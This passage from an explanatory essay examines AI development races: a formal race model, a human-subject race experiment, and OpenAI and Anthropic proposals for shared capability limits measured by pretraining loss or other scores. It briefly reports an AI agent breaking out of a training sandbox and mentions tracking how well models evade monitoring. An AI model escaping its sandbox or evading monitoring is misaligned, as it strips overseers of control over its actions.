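More enmity and more teams both raise the risk in this model. More surprisingly, so does more information about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will cut safety to make up for it, and if the other teams are also weak, it may win. When every team's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-place team and e is the level of enmity. This is the most caution the leader can take without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. A leader that is only slightly ahead therefore takes great risks.

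Risk also depends on μ, which measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. With two teams, e = 1 and all capabilities public, raising μ from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. If μ is close to zero, teams take no precautions. Adding teams can reduce the risk when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team is then unlikely to win.

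Stories about companies that fell behind could affect what people believe e to be. Someone who believes that the company in second place will end up like Blockbuster will behave as though e were close to 1, whatever its actual value. When two teams know nothing about each other's capability, increasing e from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 50%. Schillace's belief that the first company wins also implies a high e. If first-mover advantages are weaker than managers think, some of the danger in a real race comes from a mistaken belief, and better evidence could reduce that danger.

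However, the model makes strong assumptions. It has a single winner and a single launch, whereas in reality several developers survive and release new AI models every few months. In the model, precautions always slow a team down and never help it. On the other hand, each team in the model suffers the full harm of a disaster, while a real company would share that harm with everyone else and so has even less reason to be careful. The percentages follow from these assumptions and are not forecasts.

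### A race with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a similar race. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs, and analysed the choices of 338 people. Each participant played a company developing a technology and chose in every round between safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. After the first five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so a typical race lasted about nine rounds.

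The participant who went furthest won a prize of 100 points, or the two shared it if they tied. But a winner who had played unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for someone who had played unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower for someone who had done so less often.

Taking a small risk could greatly raise a participant's average score in this game. In a nine-round race in the 90% group, two participants who always played safe would each end up with 59 points. If one of them played unsafe just once, that participant would win by half a step but face a 10% chance of losing everything, for an average of about 99 points. A participant who always played unsafe against the same safe opponent would average only about 12.

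Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People in the 90% group did not play more safely than people in the 60% group, and participants' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the opponent's last move was the best predictor. When two participants were level, one who had just played safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to unsafe play if the opponent had just played unsafe.

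Falling behind also mattered, but the evidence is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step behind raised the odds of unsafe play by about a third in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048), but the effect was not statistically significant in another. Being behind did not have the same effect on participants who had just played unsafe. The paper's title emphasizes falling behind more than these results justify, especially as the researchers found the pattern only after their predictions had failed.

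Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. A setback could hurt only the player who caused it, whereas an AI accident may harm people outside the race. The participants also played online for small sums, with no colleagues, regulators or customers to answer to. The results are still useful evidence that people respond to what a rival actually does, and that this may matter more than how dangerous the technology is.

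The experiment didn't tell participants about companies like Kodak, so it didn't directly test whether such stories affect spending on safety. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give managers the same AI project and ask them to divide a budget and a timetable between development and testing. Beforehand, one group would read about a slow company that failed, another about a hasty company that failed, and a third about neither. If the stories matter, managers who read about the slow company should spend less on testing than those who read about neither.

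### Proposals to slow down together

If developers cut back on safety because they fear falling behind one another, an agreement among them could help more than a promise by any one of them. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could agree to be more careful than the race would otherwise allow. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed something similar in November 2026. Laboratories would adopt common limits on their models' capabilities and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor the models well enough.

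OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control of its future. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they argued that shared rules are necessary so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind. They added that in September, after an AI agent broke out of a training sandbox (an isolated computing environment), OpenAI had paused training and testing of its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". They did not publish an estimate of that cost or propose where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

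They suggested perplexity as a measure of capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. Researchers often use its logarithm, called pretraining loss because it measures what a model has learned from reading text in the first stage of training.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss leaves out everything a model later learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives Kaplan's examples, which use Anthropic's internal score of overall ability.

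| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's ability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| **o1** | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| **GPT-4.5** | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| **o3** | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. A laboratory could also change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Kaplan expects that companies facing a limit on the first stage of training would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models will learn unintended behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring,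 and how much they speed up AI research.

Laboratories can't enforce a common limit without showing one another how far they have got, but in the race model, this knowledge can make a race more dangerous. Publishing loss curves would help each side check that the other is keeping to an agreement, but if no agreement follows, a developer that learns it is only slightly ahead may cut its precautions. Outside inspectors could reduce this risk by checking the figures without passing them to competitors. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles for legislation proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which include inspectors with access like that of employees and a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself.

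Altman, Brockman, Kaplan and Amodei all accept that competition puts a company at a disadvantage if it alone is careful, and conclude that safety rules should apply to every company. Their argument doesn't depend on examples of companies that failed. American airlines competed under shared safety rules after deregulation in 1978, although they had a regulator that could ground them.

### When safety work speeds adoption

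Many people who work on AI safety deny that safety competes with speed. They argue that customers adopt systems they trust, and that testing prevents reversals that would take longer than the tests. Some earlier cases support them. Dow Corning kept its software tests and still finished on time, while FoxMeyer cut its tests short. Google rushed Bard, and its parent company's shares lost about $100 billion in value in a day in February 2023, when reporters noticed a factual error in the chatbot's first advertisement.

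These cases were chosen as selectively as Kodak and Blockbuster. Nobody has counted the companies that tested thoroughly and lost their market, or that launched carelessly and suffered no harm. EY reported in 2025 that companies which monitored their AI in real time and had an oversight committee were more likely to report higher revenue and lower costs. But well-run companies are more likely to have both good oversight and good results, and EY sells advice on such oversight.

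The evidence on trust is mixed too. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so many people evidently use AI without trusting it. Trust may matter more when a mistake would be serious, as in medicine, or when a customer has to sign a long contract.

Safety work is most likely to pay for itself when the company that does it would also bear the cost of an accident. The insurer in the earlier example should test if it has to pay the whole $20 million, but loses money by testing if policyholders bear half. A law requiring the insurer to compensate them would change its decision, even if its directors still thought Kodak was a good guide. Competitors face a similar problem, because one company's accident can make customers wary of all of them, so a careful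 company gets only part of the benefit of its caution.
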